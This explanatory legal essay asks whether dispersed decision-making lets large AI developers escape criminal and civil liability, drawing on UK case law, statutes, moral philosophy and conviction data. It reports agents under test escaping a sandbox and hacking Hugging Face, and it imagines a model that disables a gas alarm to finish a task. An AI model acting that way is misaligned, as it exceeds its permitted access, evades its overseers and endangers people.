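# Does organizational diffusion shield large AI developers from accountability for harms?

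## What it takes to hold a company responsible

The law treats a company as a person, separate from its shareholders, directors and staff. It can own property, make contracts, sue and commit crimes in its own name. Courts routinely convict companies. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), an options paper from the Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, reports more than 5,000 convictions of companies and other organizations in the year to September 2020, about 0.6% of all convictions. Many were for breaking environmental or trading rules that legislators wrote with companies in mind. It is harder to hold a company responsible for offences such as fraud, which were written for human beings and depend on what somebody knew or intended.

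The difficulty seems greater with large AI developers. Many teams build and test a model, committees may approve its release, and other companies may supply parts of it. Software agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a human directing each step, now do some of the work. If the model causes serious harm, perhaps no single person knew enough or made enough of the decisions to be at fault. Would the company then escape liability?

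### Attribution

A company can generally act only through people, so before a court can find that a company lied or knew of a danger, it needs a rule for deciding whose lies and whose knowledge count. Attribution is the legal step that treats people's acts, knowledge or fault as the company's. Acts are fairly easy to attribute. When a cashier sells a bottle of wine, for example, the shop sells it too. Knowledge and other states of mind are harder to attribute because a company has no mind of its own.

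The rule for whose knowledge counts as the company's can decide a case. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), a Privy Council appeal from New Zealand, a fund manager's chief investment officer and a colleague had used money it managed to buy a large stake in a listed company. The law required anyone who knew they held such a stake to disclose it. The fund manager disclosed nothing, and its board and managing director did not know about the purchase. If only their knowledge had counted, the company would have had no duty to disclose. Lord Hoffmann held that, given the policy behind the disclosure law, it was enough that the man who bought the shares with the company's authority knew about them.

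He reasoned that a company's constitution determines what its board can do in its name, and that the ordinary law of agency lets employees act for the company. Where a statute excludes the law of agency but plainly applies to companies, the court has to work out from the statute's wording and purpose whose state of mind the legislature meant to count as the company's.

In Tesco v Brent, a case about selling age-restricted videos to children, the English High Court treated a cashier's knowledge as the company's. The seller had a defence if it neither knew nor had reason to believe that the buyer was too young. Under the identification doctrine, the English common law rule that a company has a guilty mind only if someone who is its "directing mind and will" has one, the cashier's knowledge would not have counted. No director of a supermarket chain knows the age of a customer at the till, so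 the chain would have gone free where a shopkeeper working alone would be guilty. The judges did not believe that Parliament had intended that result.

Rules of attribution differ in how far down the hierarchy they reach. The identification doctrine mostly stops at the board. Since 29 June 2026, the UK has also had a senior manager rule for all crimes and companies of all sizes. Under this rule, a company commits an offence when a senior manager commits one within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, according to *UK businesses face higher risks under extension to corporate criminal liability rules*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons. In many American jurisdictions, a company is liable for the crime of any employee, whatever their rank, who acted within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This matters a good deal for AI because several of the largest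 developers are American. Civil law has long had a similar rule, vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees of any rank commit in the course of their work.

Attributing junior employees' fault to the company does not solve every case. Suppose one engineer knows that a safeguard is off, another knows that the model can break into computers, and a third schedules the test. A court may not find any one person, however junior, who is at fault. It would need either aggregation, which means combining several people's conduct or knowledge to establish the company's fault, or some way of finding fault in the company's own systems.

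### Kinds of liability

Courts decide a company's liability separately from that of the people in it, so they can convict the company alone, an individual alone, or both. Many British statutes make a director personally guilty of the company's offence if the director consented to or connived at it, and the Law Commission found that these provisions often extend to neglect.

Criminal liability has the highest standard of proof, guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A company cannot go to prison, so the usual penalty is a fine. In a guide for businesses, Giles and Bourke (2026) explain that the fine is typically unlimited in the UK and that its size depends on the seriousness of the offence and the organization's turnover. Courts can also confiscate profits, order compensation for victims or make the company publicize its conviction, and a convicted company may lose access to public contracts.

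In a civil case, the claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. A successful claim usually leads to damages, which compensate the victim, or an injunction, which orders the defendant to do something or stop doing it. Public authorities can also bring civil claims. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a cyberattack by its AI agents. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits. The state's claims are allegations until a court decides them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

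Regulatory liability arises when an agency enforces the rules of a trade. The agency can often impose a penalty itself, usually on something like the civil standard of proof, and it may be able to restrict a licence or demand changes. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, gives the example of Lingo Telecom, a phone company that the US Federal Communications Commission fined $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Regulatory liability overlaps with criminal and civil liability. Some regulators also prosecute crimes, and Bonta is asking a civil court for money penalties as well as an injunction.

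In all three kinds, liability may require fault or be strict. Fault may be intention, knowledge, recklessness (seeing a risk and unreasonably taking it) or negligence (falling below a required standard of care, whatever the person was thinking). Strict liability does not depend on proof of fault. In Harrow v Shah, an assistant in a newsagent's shop sold a lottery ticket to a child under 16 while the owners were out. The High Court still held the owners liable, because the offence was strict and the assistant's sale counted as theirs.

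Organizational structure matters much less for an offence that doesn't require proof of anyone's state of mind, because the company gains little from having its knowledge scattered across many teams. Diffusion is mostly a concern when fault must be proved. The concern is most serious in criminal law, where the standard of proof is highest and some rules for attributing fault to a company are narrow.

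### Five forms of organizational diffusion

Organizational diffusion is the spreading of knowledge, decisions and tasks so that no one person holds all the elements of a wrong. Writers on ethics and computing call the result the problem of "many hands". *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to sort the conditions under which accountability for AI fails. Several of its categories are forms of diffusion, and the scheme is useful for telling them apart. The paper also argues that some arrangements make accountability unachievable regardless of effort, which is a strong conclusion to draw from papers and interviews without data on court outcomes.

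Most of the examples below come from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Diffusion *across teams* occurs when one group has information that another group needs in order to act. An internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which draws on the company's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes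 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

When work is delegated down a chain, different people set the deadlines and watch the tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach to warn that new models were being tested without appropriate monitoring. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. If the report is accurate, the example counts against diffusion as much as for it, because leaders who have read a warning cannot easily claim that only others knew of the problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worse variant, in which the person with formal responsibility has no real power to intervene.

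Diffusion *over time* comes from turnover and handover. An engineer might approve a sandbox for one model and then leave, and a successor might run a much stronger model in it, trusting the old approval, so that each has made only part of the mistake. The model may change too. One researcher interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues asked whether a developer who set the initial parameters is still accountable after the system has spent six months learning from new data.

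A business may also spread its work across companies in a group, each a separate legal person. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names both OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with up to a hundred unnamed defendants, and refers to them together as "OpenAI". A court may still have to ask which company ran the tests and which made the safety promises.

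Last, work passes *from people to software agents*. The Attorney General alleges that hundreds of autonomous agents took coordinated action against Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. An agent is not a legal person, and the usual rules of attribution concern human minds, so it is unclear whether anything an agent "knew" could count as the company's knowledge. Agents can also start other agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a human organization has a chain of command to settle who bears ultimate responsibility, whereas an agent that coordinates others has only nominal authority over them and can see little of their reasoning.

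That describes the inside of the software, but the company can still be sued. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) is more hopeful because company law already assigns liability to the firm as a single entity, which the paper takes as a model for groups of agents. The California suit more simply alleges that the fault lies in an earlier human decision to test models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, although OpenAI knew the models were dangerous.

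Diffusion and unpredictability are different problems, though they are easy to confuse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who used it in 2004 for harms that a manufacturer could neither foresee nor control because the machine had learned its own behaviour. A programmer working alone could face that problem. The problem of many hands depends on how many people contributed, and it can arise even when everyone foresaw the danger. The Attorney General calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". If a court agrees, that would resolve the problem of unpredictability but not that of diffusion.

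### Three outcomes

People who complain that a big company got away with something may mean different outcomes. Sometimes the company is not held liable, because the prosecutor never brings a case or the court cannot attribute the wrong to the company. This is the outcome that diffusion could explain most directly.

Sometimes a company is held liable but the penalty is trivial. A $1 million fine might hurt a small phone company but barely affect a developer that spends billions on computing. Because the company has been found responsible, the remedy is a bigger fine or a different kind of court order. English sentencing guidelines already allow fines large enough to put a convicted company out of business.

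Sometimes the company is liable but no individual is. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases*, a summary of prosecutions under the UK's 2007 corporate manslaughter Act, covers 25 convictions up to April 2017. Courts also convicted a director or manager of manslaughter in only two of those cases. All but one of the companies prosecuted were small or medium-sized, so diffusion is a poor explanation for this. Individuals can also escape conviction through plea bargains. Sixteen of the 25 companies pleaded guilty, probably in part because prosecutors may drop the charges against individuals when the company does so.

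### The two claims

The argument that diffusion will shield AI developers rests partly on the claim that diffusion explains why most convicted companies are small. Under the old common law of manslaughter, English courts convicted eight companies, all small. In *Corporate criminal liability*, the outline of its reform project, the Law Commission takes a similar view, that a small company can be much easier to hold to account than a large business with more diffuse decision-making. But Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, blames the shortage of cases under the newer Act mainly on a complex enforcement environment, rather than on the need to prove that senior management was involved. If Roper is right, the conviction record is weaker evidence that diffusion protects large companies than it appears to be.

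The other claim is that AI developers are diffuse in the relevant way. A large headcount does not establish this, because a company with thousands of employees may leave the decision to run a dangerous test or release a model to five people who have all read the same risk report. The claim depends on who knew of the particular danger, who had the power to stop it, and whether the applicable rule of attribution treats those people's knowledge and actions as the company's or allows a court to combine them.

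## The legal argument that dispersed decisions defeat liability

Some rules make a company guilty only if a sufficiently senior person in it personally committed the whole offence. The owner of a small firm often meets both conditions. In a large company, the people who know most about a danger tend to be junior, and senior people know only what reaches them in reports. If courts also refuse to add together what different people did and knew, a large company could cause a death through a dozen ordinary lapses and not be guilty under such a rule.

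The logic is sound, but whether it protects a real company depends on the exact rule and on who knew what. English law has applied three different rules to deaths caused by companies since the 1990s, so the same facts can be tested under each.

### An imaginary release

Suppose an AI developer in London is about to release a model that can operate industrial equipment. In one test, the model is told to clear a backlog and switches off a gas alarm because it keeps stopping the work. An evaluator reports the result to her team. An engineer who has not seen it knows that the software monitoring the model's actions does not cover one older make of equipment, and he has put the gap on a list of things to fix. A product manager sets a release date that leaves no time to repeat the test or close the gap.

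A release committee then reads a two-page summary, which states that the model passed its safety tests with one anomaly under review but does not mention the monitoring. The chief executive approves the release on the committee's recommendation. Two months later, in a chemical warehouse in Leeds, the model switches off a gas alarm on the older equipment. The monitoring software fails to detect the shutdown, and a night worker dies.

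Some staff knew that the model might disable an alarm, and others knew that nobody would notice if it did. No one knew both, and none of them decided on the release.

### The identification doctrine

The identification doctrine took its modern form in the House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price when only full-price packs were on the shelves. The company had a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the fault was that of "another person". The judges held that the store manager, who had failed to supervise properly, was another person and not Tesco itself, so the company escaped conviction. Lord Reid explained that someone who counts as the company is not acting as its servant or agent, because his mind is the company's mind. The manager of one shop in a large chain did not have that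 standing.

The result annoyed some of the people who had passed the consumer law. Hansard (1971) records that six weeks later an MP, Mr Fletcher-Cooke, complained that nobody had imagined a large company could escape liability by blaming one of its managers. The minister replied that he would do nothing, because he thought the decision had not significantly affected the protection the law gave.

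Even a chief executive may not be senior enough to count as a company's directing mind. In *SFO v Barclays* (2018), the Serious Fraud Office alleged that the bank had made dishonest arrangements with Qatari entities. Those involved included the chief executive and the group finance director. The High Court held that they were not the bank's directing mind for that purpose because they lacked full authority to do the deal on their own. In *Corporate Criminal Liability - Clarity or Confusion?*, the barristers Seelig and Bacon (2026) point out that the prosecution's own case helped the board, since by that account the directors had not known what was happening. The executives were later acquitted.

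Until 2008, prosecutors had to use the common law offence of gross negligence manslaughter to convict a company over a death like the one in Leeds. They had to prove that someone owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the death and was bad enough to count as a crime. The identification doctrine also required that person to be the company's directing mind.

The evaluator meets neither condition. She reported what she saw, which is hardly gross negligence, and she ranks far below the board. The engineer arguably should have pressed harder about the gap, but he had no reason to think the model would switch off alarms. The product manager knew about neither problem. The committee is not a person, so the prosecutor would have to prove that a particular member was grossly negligent in accepting the summary.

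That leaves the chief executive, who probably ranks high enough if the board gave her full authority over releases. Her ignorance is not a complete defence, because the Court of Appeal held in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000) that a jury can convict a defendant of gross negligence manslaughter without evidence of their state of mind. A chief executive who approves something dangerous without asking obvious questions could therefore be guilty.

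A later case, *R v Rose* (2017), makes that harder to prove. An optometrist had failed to examine images that would have revealed a child's fatal condition. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because a serious and obvious risk of death has to be foreseeable from what the defendant knew at the time, not from what she would have known had she done her job. An executive who never opened the evaluator's report could rely on the same reasoning, since on the facts given, "one anomaly under review" does not obviously indicate a risk of death.

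A prosecutor would want to combine the evidence against different people, but courts in England and Scotland have refused to allow this. In *ex parte Spooner*, which arose from the inquest into a ferry disaster, Lord Justice Bingham said that evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against another, and that a case against a company needs evidence of the company's own guilt.

The *Attorney General's Reference* was about a high-speed train that hit a freight train at Southall in 1997, killing seven people and injuring 151. Both of the high-speed train's systems for stopping it from passing a red signal were off, and there was only one man in the cab. Counsel for the Attorney General argued that the train company had its own duty to run a safe system, so it could be liable without anyone identifying a guilty manager. He also suggested that a series of minor management failures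 could add up to gross negligence. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments and wrote that aggregation had no "proper role to play".

*Transco* is the closest case to the imaginary release because it centred on committees. After a gas explosion killed a family of four in their home, Scottish prosecutors charged the gas transporter Transco with culpable homicide, the Scottish equivalent of manslaughter. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Bad company*, they tried to extend the common law by aggregating the actions of several engineering and management committees. Transco objected that the charge identified no directing mind. The High Court of Justiciary allowed the company's appeal in *Transco Plc V. Her Majesty's Advocate* (2003), and Lord Osborne stressed that culpable homicide requires a guilty mind.

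On the facts of the Leeds death, then, the diffusion argument succeeds under the old common law, but it is fragile. If the evaluator had emailed her result to the chief executive, and the engineer his list of gaps, one senior person would have known everything, and the company's size would have made no difference.

One of the Law Commission's criticisms of the doctrine was that a company with a more complicated structure and a less involved board had a better chance of avoiding liability. A company that avoided a manslaughter conviction could still be convicted of another offence. After the judge's ruling on Southall, the train company pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence and was fined £1.5 million for what the judge called "a serious fault of senior management", although no manager was charged.

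### The senior management test

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 replaced gross negligence manslaughter for companies with a separate offence. A company is guilty if it owed the victim a relevant duty of care, the way it managed or organized its activities was a gross breach of that duty, and the breach caused the death. Under the senior management test, the way senior management managed or organized those activities must also have been a substantial element in the breach.

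The Act defines senior management as the persons who play significant roles in deciding how to manage or organize the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in actually managing or organizing them. Roper points out that the plural "persons" lets a prosecutor aggregate the acts and omissions of several senior managers, even if none of them was grossly negligent. The case against the train company lacked a single guilty individual, but the Act does not require one.

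In the Leeds death, the developer supplied a service that controlled dangerous equipment, and a prosecutor would have to persuade the court that it owed a duty to a customer's night worker. That question does not depend on how decisions were dispersed within the company. The chief executive is senior management, and the members of a committee that decides which models the company releases very probably are too. The product manager may be, depending on how much of the business the model represents. The evaluator and the engineer are not, but their actions still matter, because senior managers' conduct only has to be *a* substantial element in the breach. A jury can hear about the unread test result and the unfixed gap as part of the same failure.

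The prosecutor can then argue that senior managers chose the process that kept the two warnings apart. They allowed a dangerous result to be reduced to half a line in a summary, did not require anyone to compare test results with known gaps in monitoring, and let the amount of testing be set to fit a release date. The scattering of knowledge that was the company's defence under the identification doctrine may here be evidence against the people who organized the company that way. This seems the most important weakness in the argument from diffusion, at least where someone has died.

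The argument still has some force when the failure is local. Suppose the company had a good rule that any test involving a safety alarm must be reported in full to the chief executive, and one team leader broke it to save time. A defence lawyer could say that senior management had organized the work properly and that the breach was the team leader's. If nobody senior had reason to suspect that teams were ignoring the rule, the prosecution would struggle.

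A company's size can also affect its liability because of the word "substantial". In a passage Roper quotes, two parliamentary committees that examined the draft bill imagined a death in a factory caused by a failure of very senior management. A small company would be liable if the factory were its only unit, but a company with ten units might avoid prosecution because the people running that factory might not manage a substantial part of the whole business.

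How well the example applies to AI depends on the developer. A company that earns nearly all its money from one family of models is like the business with one factory, however many people it employs, and whoever runs the release of its main model manages a substantial part of its activities. A conglomerate that sells advertising, phones and cloud computing as well as AI is more like the owner of ten factories. But if the AI business is a separate company within the group, a prosecutor could charge that company and measure "substantial" against its activities alone.

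Convictions are still difficult to obtain. *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), an article by Kingsley Napley, a law firm that defends such cases, describes the requirements as high hurdles that focus on systemic management failures. The Law Commission originally proposed an offence based on management failure in general, without the senior management test. But if Roper is right to blame the shortage of cases mainly on enforcement, the test that a company might rely on for protection was not the main obstacle.

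### The senior manager rule

The senior manager rule in section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 again depends on an individual's offence, but that individual can be further down the hierarchy. When a senior manager commits an offence within the scope of their authority, "the organisation also commits the offence", according to the text set out by the law firm Watson Farley & Williams. An earlier version, from December 2023, covered only economic crimes.

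The definition of a senior manager comes almost word for word from the 2007 Act and covers people well below board level. Mills & Reeve's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists regional, divisional and function heads, and people in strategic roles such as compliance. Actual influence matters more than job title, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). An AI developer's head of safety, head of research or head of infrastructure could all qualify.

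The "scope of authority" condition should rarely help a company avoid liability for a release decision, because signing off a model is the sort of thing a head of safety ordinarily does. Travers Smith, another law firm, cites the government's explanatory notes, under which nobody needs to have authorized the crime itself, as long as the act was of a type that the manager was authorized to do or that someone in that position would ordinarily do.

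It is also harder for companies to avoid liability than under other recent laws. Slaughter and May note that having reasonable procedures to prevent the offence is no defence, and that the manager need not have intended to benefit the company. The rule on intent is stricter than the American one, which does require an intention to benefit the employer.

Suppose the Leeds facts were slightly different, and the head of safety received the evaluator's full report and the engineer's list on the same day, understood what they meant together, and still sent the committee the bland summary. He is not a director and has no authority to release anything. Under the identification doctrine, his guilt would not have been attributed to the company. Under section 250, if he is guilty of an offence, the company is too. Section 250 therefore deals with delegation, where one person below the board has both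 the knowledge and the power to act on it.

Section 250 does much less to address fragmentation. In the original facts nobody committed manslaughter, so the section has no offence to attribute to the company. The wording supports this reading, since the 2007 Act refers to the "persons" who make up senior management, whereas section 250 defines a senior manager as "an individual" and applies only if that individual has committed an offence. Kingsley Napley likewise write that a prosecutor using section 250 for gross negligence manslaughter would have to prove gross negligence against the senior manager personally.

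A prosecutor probably could not establish an offence by adding together the conduct of several managers, even though singular words in a statute normally include the plural under the Interpretation Act 1978, so that "a senior manager" could mean several. Several people can commit a crime together, for instance by agreeing on it or by one helping another, but each of them must meet the conditions for guilt. If three managers were each only a little careless, reading the term as plural would not make any of them guilty of an offence. The courts have not yet ruled on the point.

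*Corporate Criminal Liability Under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, a critique of the clause that became section 250, uses an example to show how oddly the two rules fit together. A tired and drunk senior manager at a well-run ferry company presses the wrong button for the bow doors and falls asleep, and the ship capsizes. The company would not be guilty under the 2007 Act, because the blunder is little evidence of how senior management ran the company, but section 250 would make it guilty of manslaughter. Conversely, a badly run company in which ten managers each made a small mistake could be guilty under the 2007 Act but not under section 250.

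The manslaughter route also has a technical problem. Section 20 of the 2007 Act abolished gross negligence manslaughter as an offence that companies can commit, and a company charged through section 250 would surely argue that the abolition still applies. Both Kingsley Napley and the critique of the bill assume that companies can be prosecuted this way. The wording of section 250 supports them because it covers any offence a senior manager commits, but a court will have to decide.

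The rule now covers all offences, so a prosecutor who cannot prove manslaughter can look for a crime that one manager committed from start to finish. For example, if a sales director told the warehouse that the monitoring covered all its equipment, knowing that this was false, the prosecutor might charge the company with fraud. The company could then be convicted, but the offence would not include the night worker's death and would not reflect very well what went wrong.

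Seelig and Bacon explain that section 250 does not apply if all the relevant conduct took place overseas and the company would not have committed an offence by doing the same things itself. A developer based abroad might try to use this exception if the whole chain of decisions had happened in San Francisco. The 2007 Act depends on where the victim suffered the fatal harm, so the Leeds death would still fall within it even if the committee had met in California.

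It is unclear how prosecutors will use the rule. They brought no cases under the 2023 version in the two and a half years it was in force. This may be partly because proving that someone below the board is a senior manager can take a great deal of evidence about how the company works. Seelig and Bacon think that prosecutors, wary of an expensive defeat, may begin with medium-sized companies, which would be disappointing because the reform was meant to deal with large ones.

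### Many hands and divided votes

Philosophers have worked on the more general problem of whether there is any blame left to assign when no individual is to blame for a bad outcome.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The article defends holding individuals responsible for what they contributed, though people often cite it as if it showed that nobody is responsible. It rejects the habits of blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organization as a whole. Someone who could have foreseen that colleagues would misuse or ignore their work does not escape responsibility just because the colleagues acted last. On this view, the evaluator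 should perhaps have asked what happened to her report. However, Thompson's argument is about moral criticism, which a person may deserve even if their conduct falls far short of gross negligence.

Committee members can also argue that their own vote made no difference. Suppose five people vote unanimously for release when three votes would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that the model would have been released anyway. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, 2012) addresses this argument with a different test of causation, under which a vote counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough for the outcome. Any three of the five votes are enough for release, but two are not. Every vote belongs to such a group of three, so all five helped to cause the release.

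On Braham and van Hees's account, a person is to blame for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid doing so. In an earlier paper, *Responsibility Voids* (2011), they argue that committees can produce outcomes for which no member is individually responsible. The release committee might be an example, because each member helped to cause the release but had only a reassuring summary to go on. If so, no committee member is individually responsible, but whoever decided what the summary should contain may still be to blame. The analysis also doesn't settle whether the company itself is at fault, because it is about the company's members.

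Christian List and Philip Pettit address that last question directly. They start from a puzzle about voting known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose a company's policy is to release a model only if it passed its safety tests *and* the monitoring will catch any failures. Three committee members have these opinions:

| | Did the model pass its tests? | Will monitoring catch failures? | Should the company release it? |
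|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority positions conflict. There is a majority for each of the two conditions for release being met, but also a majority against release. If the committee votes on the conditions and applies the policy to the results, the company releases the model even though two of the three members think it should not. If the committee votes directly on release, the company withholds the model even though a majority found each condition met.

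List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, on linked questions like these, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, give all members equal weight, treat all the questions alike, and always deliver complete and consistent group judgments. To be consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject. In *Group Agency* (2011), they infer that a well-organized group can be an agent in its own right and fit to bear responsibility. Holding only individuals responsible would sometimes leave a shortfall in responsibility, because the members might all have decent excuses for something the group did.

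The theorem is solid, but the step from it to corporate guilt is more debatable. In the table, only Ben knows about the gap in monitoring and only Chloe knows about the test. Each is outvoted on that subject, so the committee's official view is that neither problem exists. A court that treated the committee's judgment as the company's state of mind would find an honest mistake.

The fault, if there is one, is in the procedure. A checklist that lets two people outvote the only person who understands the monitoring is a poor way to decide whether to release something dangerous. Ben and Chloe could also have talked to each other once they saw how the checklist was going, and Thompson would challenge them on that point. The argument gives a lawmaker a reason to judge companies by their systems, as some criminal rules outside the UK do, but it does not help an English court applying section 250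 identify a guilty individual.

### How jurors judge companies

Even where the law allows a conviction or an award of damages, the outcome can depend on how much blame jurors think a company deserves. Experiments mostly suggest that jurors blame a sprawling company more than a person who made the same choice alone, though this evidence comes from civil cases, not criminal trials.

Valerie Hans and David Ermann, in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing* (1989), gave students an account of workers who became ill after clearing land that contained toxic waste. The defendant was "Mr. Jones" in one version and "Jones Corporation" in the other, but the conduct was the same. Students who read about the corporation judged the defendant more reckless and awarded the workers more money. Perceived recklessness explained more of the difference in awards than the belief that a corporation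 could afford to pay. It seems people expected a company to know better than an individual.

Robert MacCoun tested the explanation about money more directly in *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* (1996). Mock jurors considered claims against a company, a wealthy individual or a poor individual. They treated the company more severely than the wealthy individual, and treated the two individuals about the same. These results are hard to explain if jurors are simply harsher on defendants with more money.

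People do not always judge companies more harshly than individuals. In a 2013 study of contracts, Uriel Haran found that people tended to see an individual's breach as a broken promise, but more readily saw an organization's breach as a business decision. The kind of wrong evidently matters. A death caused by an ignored safety result is more like the Jones Corporation example than a broken contract, so an AI developer should not count on sympathy.

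These experiments compared a company with a person. They did not vary how widely knowledge was spread inside the company, so they cannot show how jurors would react to the defence that nobody had put the evaluator's and engineer's warnings together. Jurors may also never consider that defence. In the Southall case, the judge ruled on the identification doctrine at the start of the trial, and the manslaughter charges went no further. Under the 2007 Act, however, the jury decides whether the breach was gross, and jurors who expect a large company to know better would bring that expectation to their decision.

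## Which companies are convicted, by size

If diffusion protects companies, courts would convict large ones less often than small ones in similar cases. The record of UK manslaughter cases against companies fits this. Almost every convicted company has been small, and most prosecutions of large ones have failed. But prosecutors have charged so few large organizations that one or two cases could change the pattern, and large defendants have other advantages besides a complicated structure.

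### The count to 2021

Prosecutors charged 30 companies with manslaughter under the common law, and courts convicted the eight small ones already mentioned (27%), according to a doctoral thesis by Christina Patman that Roper cites. The Home Office accepted that the identification doctrine made it almost impossible to convict a large company.

Convictions under the 2007 Act rarely lead to appeals, so most cases never reach the law reports, and Roper spent several years compiling a list. By April 2021 prosecutors had charged at least 42 organizations, and courts had convicted 29 of them (69%). The first company convicted, Cotswold Geotechnical, was typical. It had eight employees and one director, so nobody needed to argue about who the senior management was. The director had been on site shortly before an unsupported pit collapsed on a geologist.

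Roper sorted the defendants by the turnover bands that judges use in sentencing. Of the 29 convicted companies, 86% were small or smaller, with a turnover of up to £10 million. Only one was large, meaning a turnover of more than £50 million. This was CAV Aerospace, which had a turnover of £73 million when it was convicted in 2015. Five of the 13 organizations that avoided conviction were large or very large.

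| Defendants under the 2007 Act, to April 2021 | Convicted | Not convicted | Share convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large or very large | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| All others | 28 | 8 | 78% |
| **Total** | **29** | **13** | **69%** |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if size made no difference. It holds the 29 convictions fixed and assumes that chance alone decides which six of the 42 defendants are the large ones. There are 5,245,786 ways to pick six defendants from 42. Exactly one of the six is a convicted company in 37,323 of them, and none is in 1,716. The probability of picking at most one convicted company is therefore about 0.007, or one in 134.

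Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test cannot identify the real one. The six large defendants differed from the other 36 in their legal budgets, their accidents and what they stood to lose, as well as in how they made decisions. The result is also fragile, since the probability would have been about 0.046 if one more large defendant had been convicted.

### Convictions since 2021

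The official figures are incomplete. *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's reply to a freedom of information request, lists 40 prosecutions and 29 convictions in England and Wales between 2011 and 2023. It lists no cases for 2019, although Roper records an acquittal at Exeter Crown Court that February. *Deadly oversight* (Holder, 2024) gives a later count from the same prosecutors of 43 cases and 32 convictions by June 2024. With the five convictions Roper found in Northern Ireland and three more in 2026, the UK total is about 40.

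The table shows ten of the companies convicted since Roper's count. Most of the details come from Kingsley Napley and from Spencer's *The impact of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*.

| Company | Business | Year | Manslaughter fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deco-Pak | Garden supplies | 2022 | £700,000 |
| Greenfeeds | Animal feed | 2022 | £2 million |
| Alutrade | Metal recycling | 2022 | £2 million |
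| FDS Waste Services | Waste | 2023 | £640,000 |
| Timmins Waste Services | Waste | 2023 | £400,000 |
| Ward Recycling | Waste | 2024 | £1.75 million |
| Stonehurst Estates | Construction | 2024 | £450,000 |
| Fairytales Day Nursery | Childcare | 2026 | £240,000 |
| UK Athletics | Sports governing body | 2026 | £350,000 |
| Cotswold Rainwater Services | Guttering | 2026 | £450,000 |

None of the convicted companies appears to be large. Clyde & Co's *Manslaughter sentencing* (2024) describes Ward as already in liquidation when the judge sentenced it. UK Athletics had revenue of £16.4 million, which makes it medium-sized, and the law firm Burges Salmon thought it unusual for even a medium-sized organization to face the charge. None of the fines reaches £3 million, where the sentencing range for large companies begins. This is only weak evidence of the companies' size, because judges can go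 below the range. UK Athletics paid £350,000, although the range for its size starts at £1.2 million.

Some of these cases are more informative about diffusion than the totals. At Fairytales, a nursery, staff trying to get a toddler to sleep held him face down, and he suffocated. The company admitted corporate manslaughter, but its owner admitted a safety offence on the basis that she did not know staff were putting children to sleep this way, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Nursery admits corporate manslaughter over death of toddler suffocated to death*. At Alutrade, two directors and a safety manager admitted safety offences on the basis that their own failings had not caused the death, but the police said the company's management as a whole amounted to corporate manslaughter.

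The UK Athletics case involved a senior manager, the "Head of Sport". A discus cage fell on the Paralympian Abdullah Hayayei in 2017, and engineers said this type of cage needed a base to withstand wind. The Crown Prosecution Service reported that the manager had helped to buy the cage before the 2012 Olympics and led its assembly and use for years afterwards. All three organizations pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide what the senior management test required. Their pleas suggest that neither an owner's ignorance nor the lack of any single manager guilty of manslaughter is much of a defence under the 2007 Act.

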